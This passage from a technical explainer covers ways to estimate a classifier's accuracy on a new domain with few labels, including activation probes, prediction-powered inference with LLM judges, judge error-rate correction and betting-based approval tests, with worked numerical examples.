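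Recalibration works, but it uses labels for five percent of the dataset, or about 700 answers. If accuracy is near 80%, those labels alone are enough to estimate it with an average error of about 1.2 points, so anyone who wants only the overall accuracy can use them directly. Recalibration is worthwhile for deciding which individual answers to trust.

A probe, a small classifier that takes the tested model's internal activations as input, can predict errors with less computation. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on trivia questions to predict, before a model had written anything, whether it would answer correctly. The probes also worked on other datasets of factual questions, for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes have transferred less well between tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*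 (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks have little in common and that even mixtures of probes didn't transfer reliably. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reconciles the two results fairly well. It reports that probes worked on new datasets within a domain, especially in mathematics, but didn't consistently transfer from factual questions to mathematics.

Probes may fail partly because they learn features of the answer instead of its correctness. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on four balanced classes instead of "right" and "wrong" to prevent this. This improved results in five of six tests on shifted data, but only for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

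### Combining a few labels with many judgements

If a company can label even a small random sample from the target domain, it can correct the bias of an error predictor instead of hoping that there is none. The standard method is prediction-powered inference, which Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval Done Right*, apply to model accuracy. With n labelled and N unlabelled texts, the estimate is

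λ × (mean judgement on the N texts) + mean over the n texts of (1 if right, otherwise 0, minus λ × judgement)

The judgement can be the model's own confidence or another model's output, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight it gets. Suppose the model's mean confidence is 88% on the restaurant company's 10,000 unlabelled reviews, and the company labels 200 others from the same collection. On those 200, mean confidence is 87% and accuracy is 79%, so confidence is 8 points too high. The estimate is then 88 − 8 = 80% if λ = 1, and 79%, the accuracy on the labelled reviews, if λ = 0.

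For any fixed λ the estimate is unbiased, however bad the judge is. Llama's false alarms on tweets, for example, would cancel out. What matters is how closely the judgements follow the right and wrong answers. If their correlation is ρ and N is very large, the best choice of λ makes n labels worth

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels. On ImageNet photographs, where Boyeau and colleagues used the tested models' own confidence as the judgement, the labels were worth about 50% more, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58.

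If λ stays at 1, a poor judge can make the estimate less precise than using the labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance for a judge that answers only "right" or "wrong". With plenty of unlabelled texts, the variance per label is the judge's error rate minus its squared bias. Without a judge, it is p(1 − p), where p is the classifier's accuracy, so it is 0.16 at 80% accuracy. The next table assumes a classifier with that accuracy, 200 labels, and a judge that marks right answers wrong as often as it marks wrong answers right.

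| Judge's error rate | Worth of 200 labels, λ = 1 | Worth with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 320 | 379 |
| 20% | 160 | 233 |

With λ = 1, using the second judge gives a worse estimate than using the labels alone, but with the best λ, it helps as much as 33 additional labels would.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no such correction can cut the number of labels by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test. This seriously limits a company that tests the newest models, since no better judge exists, but it matters less to a company that checks a small sentiment classifier with a much stronger language model.

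Another approach estimates the judge's two error rates and uses them to calculate the model's accuracy from the share of answers the judge accepts. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and accepts 78% of all answers on restaurant reviews. If a is the true accuracy, 0.9a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.78, so a is 80%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such rates into the estimate and lets them differ between groups of outputs. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) measures them on a small labelled set and uses them in a test that limits the chance of wrongly approving a model.

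The judge's error rates can shift between domains, just as the classifier's can. Reusing the two rates measured on book reviews for restaurants would require no target labels, but it could make the estimate wrong. For example, if the judge accepts 45% of wrong answers about restaurants instead of 30%, it accepts 81% of all answers, and the estimate rises to 85% while the true accuracy is still 80%.

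Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, address the decision that the restaurant company actually faces, which is whether the error rate is below a limit. Many earlier guarantees hold only as the samples grow without bound, while theirs holds for any number of labels. It works like a series of bets. A running score starts at 1, and each labelled text multiplies it by

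1 − b × (error − limit)

where b is the size of the bet and the error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With a limit of 15% and b = 0.5, a right answer multiplies the score by 1.075 and a wrong one by 0.575. If the true error rate is exactly 15%, the multipliers average 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. At higher error rates it tends to shrink. The chance that it ever reaches 10 is therefore at most 10%, and the company can approve the classifier once it does. A classifier with an error rate of 8% would typically need about 100 labels.

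A good judge speeds this up by making the observed errors less noisy. The method of Park and colleagues tries several values of λ side by side and shifts weight towards those that have worked best so far. In a simulation, it settled near 0.9 for a judge that was right 99% of the time, near 0.5 for one right 90% of the time, and at 0 for one right 70% of the time, which means it ignored the last judge. They prove that the method needs no more labels than the labels-only test, provided that the permitted chance of a wrong approval is small enough.

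All these guarantees depend on how the labelled texts were chosen. Boyeau and colleagues and Park and colleagues both require the labelled and unlabelled texts to be random draws from the same distribution, so their guarantees don't hold when the labelled texts are book reviews and the unlabelled ones are restaurant reviews. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that combines judges with human feedback assumes that earlier results don't affect how texts are sampled.

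This means the company can't label only the reviews that the error predictor flags, because the classifier will look worse on those than it is overall. The company can still label flagged reviews more often than others if it fixes the probabilities in advance and corrects for them. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for these methods, includes this option. If the company labels 40% of the flagged reviews and 5% of the rest, each flagged review in the sample stands for 2.5 reviews and each of the others for 20.
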